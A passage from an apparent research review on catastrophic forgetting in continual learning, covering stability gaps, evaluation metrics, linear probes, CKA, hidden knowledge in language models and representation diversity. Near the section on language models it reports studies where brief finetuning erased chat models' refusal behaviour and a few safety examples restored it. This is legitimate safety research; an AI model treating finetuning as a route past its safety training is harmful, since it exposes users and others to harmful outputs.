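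Several methods make the switch less abrupt. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2026) gradually replaces the old training objective with the new one. On Split CIFAR-10, each new image starts with a weight of zero in the loss, and the weight rises over a set number of steps. This substantially reduced the drop, as would be expected if the drop happens because the new gradient arrives at full strength while the old one is near zero. *Overcoming the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (Harun and Kanan, 2023) reduced the stability gap in large pretrained networks and cut the computation needed to update them.

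*STABLE* (Li, Coppola and colleagues, 2026) instead limits how far the weights may move from where the last task left them. Its optimiser strengthens the pull back towards those weights when the distance exceeds a set limit and weakens it when the distance falls below. On fifty CIFAR-100 tasks, a pretrained network with small trainable corrections reached 1.3% accuracy with Adam and 88.8% with the new optimiser, compared with 92.3% for joint training. These results reflect both lasting and temporary forgetting, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from reducing the temporary kind.

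Whether the gap matters depends on when people use the model. If an engineer trains a copy and releases it only when training ends, users never see the drop, and its only effect is the extra training needed to relearn what was lost. Users do encounter the drop when a system answers questions while it learns, and De Lange and colleagues add that an adversary who controls the data could trigger drops deliberately.

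Papers differ in when they measure accuracy. One score in *From Generic to Dedicated* (2026), *averaged anytime accuracy*, uses only accuracies measured at task ends, despite its name. *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom* (2026) reports the lowest accuracy from tests every 50 batches, along with accuracy on each incoming batch before the network trains on it. These two measures can favour different methods. The lowest accuracy of DER++, which replays the network's stored outputs along with old images, was 6.5 points higher than that of the paper's own system, but DER++ was slightly less accurate on incoming batches (97.0% compared with 97.7%).

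### Accuracy on the next examples

Testing on incoming examples takes little compute, needs no task boundaries and can run continuously. Researchers call the running share of correct answers online accuracy, and many use it to measure how quickly a model adapts. Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues showed in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* (2023) that a model can have high online accuracy without using the images.

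A "blind" classifier predicts the most common label among the last few examples. On CGLM, a time-ordered stream of photographs with 10,788 landmark classes, repeating the previous label was right 50% of the time, compared with 0.01% for random guessing. On CLOC, a time-ordered stream of photographs with 713 location classes, using the last ten labels gave 17%. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (2023) likewise attributes this kind of overfitting to images of the same category arriving in bursts.

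Neural networks can also exploit the bursts. Hammoud and colleagues froze a pretrained network and trained its last layer only on the most recent images. The network reached 82% online accuracy on CGLM, more than 30 points above the best earlier method, but at the end of the stream it scored 5% on test images from the whole period.

Near-future accuracy corrects for this by testing on an example S steps further ahead. S is the smallest shift at which the blind classifier, which never sees the images, does no better than chance. That was 256 images for CGLM and 16,384 for CLOC. On this measure, networks trained only on recent images lost about 70 points on CGLM, while networks trained on a uniform sample of all past images changed little and scored higher. When each method was allowed several updates per batch, the best was a replay method designed to retain old classes, with 38% on CGLM and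 16% on CLOC. With only one update per batch, a nearest-neighbour classifier on frozen features led on CGLM with 29%.

Testing further ahead makes the score harder to interpret, because the world may also change during the next 16,384 photographs, and a lower score would then reflect both slow adaptation and real novelty. A photo site might also benefit from guessing that the next upload resembles the last, but online accuracy then measures how predictable the stream is rather than how well the model recognises images.

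The split benchmarks are an extreme case of how guessing can inflate online accuracy. While a network trains on twos and threes, every incoming digit is one or the other, so guessing between them is right about half the time, even if the output head covers ten digits. Researchers still commonly use online accuracy to choose a method's settings, as in *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025).

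### How wrong is a wrong answer?

Testing more often still measures only whether each answer is right or wrong. *The Gentle Collapse* (Anwar, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four classes, where class 0 is correct. After a second task, network A assigns the classes probabilities of 0.48, 0.49, 0.02 and 0.01, and network B assigns 0.05, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.15. Both answers are wrong, so they count the same toward accuracy, although A nearly chose the right class.

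They propose six scores that separate such cases, each averaged over test images and running from 0 to 1. True-label rank uses the position of the correct class when one sorts the C classes by probability:

TLR = 1 − (rank − 1)/(C − 1)

Confusion margin compares the correct class's probability p_y with the highest probability:

CM = 1 + p_y − max_c p_c

Two variants of the rank score give more weight to positions near the top. The other two scores are the probability of the correct class and a rescaled version of the ordinary training loss, −ln p_y. For the two networks, the calculations give:

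| Measure | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0 | 0 |
| Rank of the correct class | 2nd | 4th |
| True-label rank | 0.67 | 0 |
| Confusion margin | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| Probability of the correct class | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Loss (lower is better) | 0.73 | 3.00 |

Anwar and colleagues trained a network with replay on five CIFAR-100 tasks of twenty classes and computed every score for each class after each pass over the data. Accuracy on a class was exactly 0% in 31 observations. The middle half of the confusion margins in those observations ranged from 0.32 to 0.50, and the median true-label rank was 0.65. They take this as evidence that classes with the same zero accuracy have been forgotten to different degrees.

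The evidence for the confusion margin is weaker than it looks. In the same observations, the middle half of the probabilities for the correct class, p_y, lay between 0.00 and 0.01. When p_y is almost zero, the margin is almost 1 − max_c p_c, so its spread mostly reflects how confidently the network predicted a wrong class. A network that divided its probability evenly among a hundred classes would have a margin close to 1, even though its predictions would carry no information about the correct class.

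True-label rank is more informative here. A score of 0.65 puts the correct class about 36th out of 100, somewhat better than chance. If the ranking includes classes the network hasn't trained on yet, they may account for part of that advantage, because training pushes their scores down.

Both scores also miss the early stages of forgetting, because they equal 1 whenever the answer is right. If the correct class's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.51, neither score changes. Li and colleagues instead use a margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. It is positive when the answer is right and can shrink before the answer changes. They prove that if moving the weights a distance d changes each class score by at most k·d, the margin shrinks by at most 2k·d, since the correct class's score can fall by k·d while another rises by k·d. An answer with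 a margin larger than 2k·d therefore can't flip. They report that a measure of forgetting based on this bound has a rank correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 with measured forgetting.

Anwar and colleagues also tested whether the finer scores are useful for training. In one experiment, they gave replayed images more weight in the loss when their scores were low. The best variant raised final accuracy from 36.3% to 37.0% and cut forgetting by 1.3 points, but three of the six variants were less accurate than plain replay.

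A second experiment gave clearer results. The network chose which classes to replay according to the recent trend in each class's score, estimated over ten passes. On CIFAR-100, averaged over three runs, the results in percent were:

| Signal used to choose replay | Final accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| None (uniform replay) | 36.3 | 53.2 |
| Accuracy | 37.8 | 50.7 |
| True-label rank, logarithmic version | 41.7 | 44.5 |
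| Confusion margin | 40.7 | 46.3 |
| Plain loss | 41.4 | 43.7 |

When the trend covered only three passes, accuracy gave 34.8%, while the logarithmic rank score and plain loss each gave about 41.1%. Accuracy on a class jumps as images cross the decision boundary, so its slope over a short period is mostly noise.

Plain loss had the lowest forgetting in the table and was as stable as rank over the short period. Anwar and colleagues accept that the important difference is between continuous signals and right-or-wrong ones. Their results support using a continuous signal, but give little reason to prefer a new score to the loss, which every training run already computes. The strongest evidence for rank comes from TinyImageNet, a harder set of 200 classes, where rank and loss reduced forgetting by similar amounts but the results for loss varied about three times as much between runs.

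Like accuracy, rank, margin, confidence and loss are computed from the network's outputs. In Łapacz and colleagues' experiment, final accuracy was 25.5% when the trained head classified the features and 38.8% when the same features were classified by comparing them with class averages. No score computed from the head's outputs could have revealed this difference.

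## When accuracy falls, is the knowledge gone from the network?

Researchers can test whether a network's features still support an old task by replacing its output head, usually with a linear probe. If the network scores 20% on the old task and a newly trained head on the same features scores 65%, much of the lost accuracy was due to the old head.

### How a linear probe works

To find out what a network still holds about task j after it has trained through task i, an experimenter takes four steps:

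1. Freeze every layer below the output head, and discard the head.
2. Run task j's training images through the frozen layers and record each image's representation.
3. Train a new linear classifier to predict the labels from those representations.
4. Measure the new classifier's accuracy on task j's test images. Call the result P(i,j).

The gap between P(i,j) and the network's own accuracy R(i,j) measures how much of the information in the features the head fails to use. The drop from P(j,j), measured just after the network learned the task, to P(i,j) shows how much the features have deteriorated. Davari, Asadi and colleagues called this drop representation forgetting in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022). Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann call it deep forgetting in *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025), and call the loss at the output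 shallow forgetting.

Davari and colleagues show why the distinction matters with an extreme case in which training on a new task only changes the order of the features. The old head would multiply each feature by the wrong weight, and accuracy would collapse. The representation would still hold the same information, so a probe would score as well as before.

A probe's accuracy is not something the network can achieve unaided, though, because the experimenter trains the probe on labelled data from the old task. A linear probe also finds only information that a linear classifier can use. The most serious problem is that a probe can learn a good deal from features that the network did not learn from the old task. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a study of how to make networks forget chosen data, reports an example. A probe on a CIFAR-10 network recognised 98.2% of the test images in one class,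 and a probe on a network retrained without that class still recognised 45.1% of them. General features learned from the other classes were enough for that, so a probe score of 45% on an old class would not be evidence that a network remembers it.

### Plain finetuning under a probe

Davari and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ten tasks of ten CIFAR-100 classes, with a separate head for each task. Each method reached about 82% on the first task just after learning it. After all ten tasks, accuracies in percent were:

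| Method | Task 1, own head | Task 1, probe | All tasks, own heads | All tasks, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | 20.8 | 64.8 | 35.5 | 70.8 |
| LwF | 36.2 | 70.1 | 47.7 | 73.4 |
| Replay, 5 stored images per class | 52.1 | 74.2 | 54.8 | 75.7 |
| Replay, 20 stored images per class | 61.3 | 76.0 | 65.2 | 76.4 |

On average, finetuning ends 30 points behind the larger replay memory when measured with the network's own heads, but less than 6 points behind when measured with probes. Making the finetuned network four times as wide left its accuracy on the first task almost unchanged, at 21.2%, but raised the probe's accuracy from 64.8% to 70.5%. Someone looking only at the network's own accuracy would conclude that extra width does not reduce forgetting.

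Some of this surviving information can be used with only a few images per class. Davari's group finetuned a network without old images, using a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space and pushes others apart. After training, a nearest-mean classifier built from five images per class scored 53.9% over all tasks, close to the 54.8% of a network that had replayed five images per class throughout training.

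They concluded that representations under plain finetuning "undergo minimal forgetting" in many commonly studied cases. "Minimal" fits their result on CIFAR-10 split into two tasks, where the probe lost under 6 points while the network's own accuracy fell from about 85% to 64%. It fits the ten-task sequence less well, because the probe's accuracy of 64.8% was about 17 points below the network's original accuracy on the first task.

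### Compared with what?

Zhang, Dou and Wu (2022), in *Feature Forgetting in Continual Representation Learning*, evaluated the network on held-out tasks instead of old ones. At each stage of training, they finetuned it on samples from a held-out task and tested how well it did. The average result over several draws measures how useful the representation is for unseen tasks of the same kind. They used CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, each split into twenty tasks, and Stream-51, a streaming image dataset, split into eight.

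The representation kept improving as the network learned more tasks, so this study also found no catastrophic forgetting in it. But it improved much more slowly than under joint training, and the gap grew with the number of tasks, fastest over the first ten or so. Changing the network's size, the optimiser or the amount of data per task didn't remove the gap. Replay and regularisation raised accuracy on old tasks considerably but hardly improved the representation.

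Forgetting is only one possible explanation for that gap. Zhang and colleagues also list overfitting to each task's quirks, noisier gradients and overspecialisation on the latest task. To observe forgetting directly, they built artificial tasks whose underlying features they knew. Odd-numbered tasks used one set of features and even-numbered tasks another. The network's first-layer weights moved towards the first set during odd tasks and away from it during even ones, so the network had to keep relearning what it had partly lost. The similarity between the weights and the first set levelled off at about 0.8.

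*Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting* (Hess, Verwimp and colleagues, 2023) separates two processes that these experiments mix together. Feature forgetting is the drop in probe accuracy on a task after the network moves on to other tasks. Knowledge accumulation is the rise in probe accuracy on a task the network never trains on. Both happen at once because ordinary photographs have much in common, so a network that learns to recognise birds also learns something useful about dogs.

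This means that a probe for a new task scores well above chance before the network has seen any of that task's data. Hess and colleagues therefore divide what the network lost by what it had gained:

relative forgetting = (r(j,j) − r(j+n,j)) / (r(j,j) − r(j−1,j))

where r(i,j) is the accuracy-matrix entry, measured either at the output or with a probe, and n is the number of later tasks. Take an invented example with five classes. A probe scores 60% before the network trains on the task, 75% just after and 61% at the end. The network's own head scores 20%, 75% and 21%. The probe fell by 14 points and the head by 54, so the features look robust. But the task had added only 15 points to the probe's accuracy, and 14 of them are gone. Relative forgetting is 93% for the probe and 98% for the head. (The ratio becomes unstable when a task adds very little, because the denominator is then close to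 zero.)

Hess's group found this pattern on MiniImageNet, with nineteen training tasks of five classes each. Except for the first few tasks, probes and output heads lost about the same share of what they had gained. The first tasks looked more robust. To find out why, the researchers trained a second network on the same sequence with one task left out. Just after that task, probe accuracy on it was 12 to 23 points higher in the network that had trained on it. After all nineteen tasks, the gap was 0.1 to 2.3 points, roughly the size of the measurement error, so whatever the network retained about the task could have come from training on the others.

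This forgetting also slows knowledge accumulation. Hess and colleagues built a reference learner that trains exactly like finetuning but saves a copy of the network after every task, then trains one probe on the combined features of all the copies. From the end of the first task onward, its accuracy on a held-out task improved by 27.4%, compared with 9.3% for finetuning. They chose this reference over joint training because a jointly trained network also learns to distinguish each class from many more others, which would improve its features even if finetuning caused no forgetting.

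Among ordinary methods, LwF came closest to the reference. Replay with 20 images per class forgot a smaller share of what it learned than finetuning did, but it accumulated no more knowledge, partly because it learned each new task less well. PackNet, which reserves separate weights for each task, forgot nothing but accumulated the least knowledge.

The two readings are therefore compatible. Davari's group compared the probe with the network's own output, which is the right comparison for an engineer who wants to recover the old classes and has some labelled images of them. Hess's group tested whether the network remembers the task, and rightly compared the probe with a network that had never trained on it. Davari's experiments did not include such a network, so it is unclear how much of the 64.8% came from the first task rather than the nine that followed. Their curves also mostly follow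 the first task, where Hess and colleagues found the features most robust.

In *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, Trivedi and Melwani (2026) finetuned a ResNet-18 on ten CIFAR-100 tasks. Accuracy on the first task fell from 54.8% to zero, while the probe kept 76% of its earlier accuracy (46.8% against 61.6%). They conclude that forgetting is mainly a failure of access. Their own results give a reason to doubt this. After the tenth task, a classifier trained on the first block of layers scored 66.9% on the first task, well above the 54.8% the whole network had reached when it first learned it. Early layers detect simple patterns that help with almost any photograph, so a high score there is weak evidence that the network remembers this task.

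### What is left, and how long it lasts

Lanzillotta and colleagues reached a view close to Hess's by studying the geometry of the features. Late in training, the representations of each class's images cluster tightly around their average. These class averages span a small set of directions, the active subspace, and training updates act only within it. Without replay, the averages of old classes had almost no component in the active subspace soon after a task switch, and neither did the averages of classes the network had not yet seen.

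What remains of an old class lies in the other directions, where only weight decay acts on it. Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at each update. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, the remaining average shrinks by a factor of (1 − ηλ) per step. If η = 0.01 and λ = 0.0005, about 61% of it would be left after 100,000 steps. Weight decay also helps keep the remainder detectable, because it limits the growth of features that would otherwise obscure it. So the theory predicts that old classes leave a weak, fragile trace, which need not vanish.

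Lanzillotta's group found that replaying a small memory of old images protected the features, preventing most deep forgetting on CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and a set of bird photographs. The output head needed a far larger memory, and the gap between features and head closed only when the network could replay nearly all the old data. The group argues that many different boundaries can separate a handful of stored images perfectly, but most of them misclassify other images of the same classes. The gap was much smaller when each task had its own head than when all tasks shared one, and pretrained networks showed almost no deep forgetting.

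In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) asked the same question about individual features. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a representation as a long list of numbers, most of them zero, so that each number tends to correspond to one visual pattern. They trained it on the representation of a task just after the network learned that task, and recorded which patterns were active. After later tasks, many patterns seemed to disappear. Fitting a linear map from the new representation back to the old one recovered a large share of the missing patterns, though fewer as tasks accumulated. Like a probe, the map is fitted on the old task's data, so we also need to know how many patterns it would recover from a network that had never trained on that task.

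### Do the more accurate methods have better representations?

Probes can also show where a method's accuracy comes from. In *Towards More Diverse Evaluation of Class Incremental Learning*, Cha, Kwak and colleagues (2025) used them to test several leading class-incremental methods and found that some learned worse representations than a naive baseline. Their earlier preprint, *Towards More Objective Evaluation of Class Incremental Learning* (2022), describes the tests on ImageNet-100, which contains 100 classes of photographs. The researchers froze each final network, retrained its last layer on the training data of all 100 classes, and measured test accuracy. They repeated this on three other image datasets to see how well the features transferred.

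In one version of the benchmark, the network learned ten classes at a time. In the other, it learned fifty classes first and then five at a time. All the methods except joint training stored some old images. Final accuracies, in percent, were:

| Method | Equal tasks, own head | Equal tasks, probe | Large first task, own head | Large first task, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning with stored images | 37.2 | 56.1 | 37.0 | 56.1 |
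| BiC | 44.6 | 61.6 | 46.5 | 60.6 |
| PODNet | 50.7 | 53.4 | 64.4 | 68.3 |
| SSIL | 53.1 | 55.4 | 61.7 | 66.5 |
| AFC | 54.9 | 55.7 | 67.9 | 68.1 |
| Joint training | 75.6 | 74.3 | 75.4 | 74.0 |

With equal tasks, AFC beats finetuning by almost 18 points, yet linear probes on their features score about the same. AFC's accuracy is within a point of its probe's, so its head does nearly as well as a linear classifier can on those features, while finetuning's head falls 19 points short of its probe. BiC, which corrects the head's bias towards new classes, has the best representation of the five continual methods but ranks fourth on accuracy. Its features also transferred best to the other datasets, at 52.2% against 46.4% for AFC.

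With a large first task, the accurate methods do have better representations, but most of that quality was there after the first task. AFC's probe scored 63.3% after the first fifty classes and 68.1% after ten more tasks. PODNet and AFC penalise changes to the network's features, which is a good strategy when the features are already good.

The first network was also better in some methods than in others for reasons unrelated to continual learning, such as how many passes each method made over the first task. When Cha and colleagues shortened the first stage of training for PODNet and AFC to match SSIL, PODNet went from leading SSIL by nearly 3 points to trailing it by about 1. A published ranking can therefore depend on how well each network learned the first task, before any continual learning began.

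### Which layers change

Another approach compares a network's representations before and after new training directly, without labels. The most common score is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Show the same m images to both versions of the network, and write the activations of one layer as matrices X and Y, with one row per image and each column shifted to have a mean of zero. Linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

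where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It runs from 0 to 1. According to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), it is high when pairs of images with a large inner product in one representation also have a large one in the other. Rotating or rescaling all the features leaves it unchanged.

*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) applied CKA to networks of three designs that learned CIFAR-10 in two halves. Layers near the input barely changed during the second task, while layers near the output changed a great deal. Freezing the lowest layers during the second task hardly affected how well the network learned it. After the second task, resetting the highest layers to their weights from the end of the first task recovered much of the lost accuracy, while resetting the same number of lowest layers recovered much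 less. EWC and replay both reduced the change in the higher layers, and reduced it more when applied more strongly.

Ramasesh and colleagues also analysed forgetting in the output head alone, using a simplified model in which the features stay fixed after the first task. The more an old image's features overlap with those of the new images, the more the model's output on the old image can change. Training on the new task can't disturb the old answers if there is no overlap. If the two tasks are identical, the overlap is large but further training does no harm. Forgetting should therefore be worst for tasks of intermediate similarity, and they found this pattern in experiments on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes.

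Davari and colleagues repeated the two-task experiment with probes on each block of a ResNet and set the results beside Ramasesh's CKA scores:

| Block | Probe on task 1, before task 2 | Probe on task 1, after task 2 | CKA, before against after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (nearest the input) | 63.5 | 64.6 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 68.2 | 69.5 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 71.6 | 71.3 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 77.6 | 76.5 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 80.1 | 79.0 | 0.31 |
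| 5 (nearest the output) | 85.8 | 80.1 | 0.22 |

In block 4, CKA fell to 0.31 but probe accuracy dropped by only one point. The representation changed a lot, yet it remained almost as useful for the old task. CKA doesn't measure whether a change helps or hurts, so an improvement on the old task would lower the score too.

CKA also has statistical weaknesses. In *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026), moving 2% of the data points far enough drove CKA close to zero, although the other 98% were identical. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that CKA tends towards 1 even for unrelated random matrices when there are many more features than images. A debiased version fixes this, but *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025)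 found that a popular corrected estimator can give very low scores to perfectly aligned representations when it samples few neurons. This is a bigger problem for brain recordings than for artificial networks, because researchers can record every unit in an artificial network. In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove that CKA has no unbiased estimator and propose a related distance that has one. CKA can still help identify which layers to examine, as it did for Ramasesh's group, but probes and layer resets are better evidence of what those layers have lost.

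### Hidden and erased knowledge in language models

Language models allow a cleaner test, because an experimenter can invent facts that no other training data could supply. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), Zheng, Cai and colleagues generated biographies of 200,000 fictitious people and trained a model on 100,000 of them. They then taught it to answer questions about those people, and later about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of training on the new people, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

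To test whether the facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained the damaged model on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Knowing one person's birthday doesn't help with another's, so a model that had lost the facts would score near zero. After retraining, versions of the model from those first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and the version from the end of the second stage scored 96%. Generally useful features, which complicate the image results, can't explain this recovery. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. In their account, the model keeps its knowledge but loses its alignment with the task, meaning its ability to apply the knowledge to that kind of question. Freezing the model's lowest layers during the second stage raised final accuracy on the old task from 11% to 44%, compared with at most 22% for the established continual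 learning methods they tried.

Safety training can fail in the same way. Zheng's group found that a brief finetuning run lowered the safety score of Llama 2, a 2023 chat model, from 100% to 0%, and that ten examples of refusals brought it back to about 99%. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models that stopped refusing harmful requests after finetuning on harmless data. They decoded each intermediate layer as if it were the last. The signal for refusing still grew through the later layers, but the signal for complying now grew earlier and ended up larger. A few safety examples restored refusals, which suggests that the models did not have to relearn what to refuse from scratch.

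Recovery after brief retraining shows that knowledge survived, but it doesn't explain how a model can lose access to so much so quickly. Palit, Draye and colleagues worked out one mechanism in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026). They trained a model on two sets of invented facts, A and B, then on new facts whose answers came from the same pool as B's. Recall of A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly recovered without further training on A, then slowly declined.

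They explain this with a small model of memory. Each fact has a key, which stands for its subject, and all keys share a common component of strength α. When the network takes a training step on new fact b, the internal state of old fact a moves in proportion to the overlap between their keys, which is approximately α for every pair. Averaged over the new facts, the state of every old fact therefore moves by

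dh_a/dt ≈ −α · (average error on the new facts)

which is the same for all of them. The old facts keep their positions relative to one another, but the whole group shifts towards the new answers, and A's answers lose out. The recovery comes from normalisation, a standard step that rescales each internal state to a fixed size. As the shared shift grows, rescaling shrinks the part of each state that identifies the individual fact. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift gets in their way too, so training undoes it and A's facts become readable again. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact keep building up, and those cause the lasting loss. In the full network, subtracting the shared part of the change removed the collapse entirely and left only the slow decline.

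Palit and colleagues then tested OLMo 2 1B, a small pretrained language model, on real facts it had answered correctly beforehand. When they trained it on new facts about invented people with randomly assigned employers and cities, its recall of the old facts collapsed and then recovered. When the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers, recall never recovered. The researchers argue that a product's type is a clue to its maker, so the shared shift stays useful and training does not undo it. The two kinds of fact also differ in other ways, and the researchers tested only one pretrained model.

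They could still restore most of the old facts in both cases by removing the single largest direction from the change in each weight matrix. Removing a random direction of the same size did nothing. The edit also made the model lose some of the new facts. But once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than the unedited model had when its accuracy on the new facts was the same.

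## How is the diversity of a representation measured, and what does it show?

A probe uses a task's labels to test what the features hold about that task. Other measures describe the features without labels, by measuring how many independent directions they use and how many units contribute something the other units don't. A layer of 512 units that all respond to the same pattern may be enough for the current task, but it provides very little to build on when learning the next one.

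### Counting directions

Researchers show the network n images and record one layer's activations as a matrix Φ, with one row per image and one column per unit. A column that is a weighted sum of other columns adds nothing that a linear classifier could use. The ordinary rank of a matrix is the number of columns left after dropping these redundant ones, but slight numerical noise gives nearly every matrix full rank. Researchers therefore use the singular values σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ …, which measure how large the activations are along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each singular value by the sum of them all gives shares p_k that add up to 1.

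Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, computed two summaries of these shares. Effective rank is the exponential of their entropy:

erank(Φ) = exp(−Σ_k p_k ln p_k)

It equals 1 when one direction holds everything, and q when q directions have equal shares. The 99% rank is the smallest number of directions, starting with the largest, whose shares add up to more than 0.99. Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, use effective rank and a third formula, (Σσ_k²)² / Σσ_k⁴, which gives even less weight to small singular values. Two invented layers show how far the three can differ:

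| Normalised singular values | 99% rank | Effective rank | (Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The 99% rank is the same for both layers, because even the second layer passes 99% only when its last direction is counted. Effective rank shows that the second layer is close to one-dimensional. Its weak directions may still be useful, since a new output head can multiply a weak feature by a large weight.

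Dohare's group calls the 99% rank "stable rank", but Joudaki's group uses that name for the third formula, so a "stable rank" for the second layer could be 4 or 1. In *Continual Learning with Query-Only Attention*, Bekal, Pujari and Kelly (2025) apply the entropy formula to the curvature of the loss, so "effective rank" doesn't always describe features.

Joudaki and colleagues subtract each unit's average activation from the matrix before applying the third formula. Without this step, units whose output is never negative can make the layer look less diverse than it is, because their average activation alone can produce a large first singular value.

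### Dead, duplicate and always-on units

Most of the networks in these studies use ReLU units. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A dead unit outputs zero for every image, so its column in Φ is all zeros. Two duplicate units have nearly proportional columns, so the second adds almost nothing to the first.

Counting either kind requires a threshold. Dohare and colleagues count a unit as dead on Permuted MNIST if it outputs zero for all of 2,000 random images, and on CIFAR-100 if it is active less than 1% of the time. Joudaki and colleagues set the threshold at 5%, so they would count a unit that responds to 3% of images as dead, while neither of Dohare's criteria would.

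Joudaki's group calls two units duplicates when the cosine similarity of their columns exceeds 0.95. This test can wrongly match unrelated units. For example, two unrelated units that each average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, have an expected cosine similarity of about 0.96.

A unit can also fail in the opposite way, by being active for every image. Its output is then z, a linear function of the layer below, so the unit adds no nonlinearity. *Load Balancing Neurons* (Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling, 2026) uses the firing rate, the fraction of inputs for which z is positive, to look for both failures. A rate near 0 indicates a dead unit and a rate near 1 an always-on unit.

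They applied it to networks training on a long series of two-class ImageNet tasks. ReDo, one of the methods compared, resets units whose activity falls below a threshold. It removed nearly all the dead units, but most units then fired for 75% to 95% of inputs, and accuracy was lower than with the other remedies. Counting only dead units would have missed this problem.

Firing rates don't reveal duplicates. Robine and colleagues write the pattern of active and inactive units as s = (s_1, …, s_M) and split its entropy into two parts:

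H(s) = Σ_i H(s_i) − TC(s)

The first part depends only on each unit's firing rate and is largest when every unit fires half the time. The second, the total correlation, measures how much the units repeat one another. Two units that each fire for half the images have ideal rates, but if they always fire together, they supply one bit of information about the image instead of two. Effective rank falls when units duplicate one another, but it can stay high when every unit is always on, because the layer then acts as a linear map, which needn't lose any directions.

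### Less forgetting and easier learning

Continual learning researchers took up diversity partly to explain a finding about transfer. Learning accuracy, the usual measure of how well a network learns new tasks, can understate the quality of its features, because EWC and similar methods restrict training on the new task to protect the old ones. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem in *Is forgetting less a good inductive bias for forward transfer?* by using a k-shot probe. After each task, they fitted a linear probe to k training images per class from the next task, which the network had not seen, and measured its accuracy on that task's test images. The transfer score is the average over all tasks. With k as low as 5, the probe has little data to learn from, so its accuracy depends heavily on the network's features.

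Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on twenty five-class CIFAR-100 tasks, with a separate head for each, and repeated the run with five task orders. They compared finetuning and replay with three other methods. A-GEM is a version of GEM that needs less computation and aims to keep the average loss on stored examples from rising. Multitask training adds the data from all earlier tasks to the current one. FOMAML also uses all the earlier data, and trains the network so that a few more updates on any task it has seen will improve its results on that task.

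Networks that forgot less also transferred better. Across methods and runs, the rank correlation between forgetting less and transferring better was 0.88 to 0.92 for k of 5, 10 and 20, and 0.86 to 0.88 when the network started from ImageNet pretraining. The correlation was weaker on other benchmarks. It was 0.56 to 0.68 on Split CIFAR-10, and 0.16 to 0.62 on a version of CIFAR-100 where each task has one class from each of twenty broad categories. The lowest value could easily be due to chance.

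A strong correlation doesn't show that remembering old tasks caused the better transfer. FOMAML forgot least and transferred best on Split CIFAR-100, but it also kept training on all the earlier data, which could have improved its features for reasons unrelated to forgetting. In Hess's experiments, replay reduced forgetting without improving transfer to unseen tasks.

### A diversity score that includes class separation

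Chen and colleagues proposed that less forgetful networks transfer better because their features are more diverse and separate the classes more clearly. To test this, they collected the features of the m test images of the next task in a matrix Ψ with D columns. For each class c, Ψ_c holds the rows for that class's m_c images. The score is

FDiv = log det(I + αΨᵀΨ) − Σ_c (m_c/m) log det(I + α_c Ψ_cᵀΨ_c)

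with α = D/(mε²), α_c = D/(m_c ε²) and ε = 0.5. The paper prints the formula without the weights m_c/m, which belong to the earlier measure it follows. Without them the score could never be positive, because the determinant of I + A + B never exceeds the product of the determinants of I + A and I + B for matrices of this kind. The published scores are all positive, so the calculations presumably included the weights.

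The first term equals Σ_k log(1 + ασ_k²), where σ_k are the singular values of Ψ. It grows when the features spread over more directions. Unlike effective rank, it also grows when all the activations get larger, unless the experimenter first scales them to a fixed length. The second term does the same calculation within each class, and subtracting it lowers the score when features within a class are scattered.

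The score therefore combines two properties, and a high value could come from either one. If every class spreads through the feature space in the same way as the whole set of images, the two terms are equal and the score is zero, however many directions the features use. A linear classifier would do badly on such features, so the score is a reasonable measure of how easy the next task will be. It is a poor measure of diversity alone, and unlike effective rank it needs labels.

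Chen and colleagues conclude that less forgetful representations tend to be more diverse and discriminative, but their results for Split CIFAR-100 give little support to this. In the table, forgetting is the average change in accuracy on old tasks, in points, so values nearer zero are better. The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | Forgetting, from scratch | Diversity, from scratch | Forgetting, pretrained | Diversity, pretrained |
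|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | −25.8 | 224.3 ± 3.6 | −24.3 | 263.3 ± 27.5 |
| A-GEM | −18.7 | 224.5 ± 2.9 | −20.1 | 260.0 ± 20.3 |
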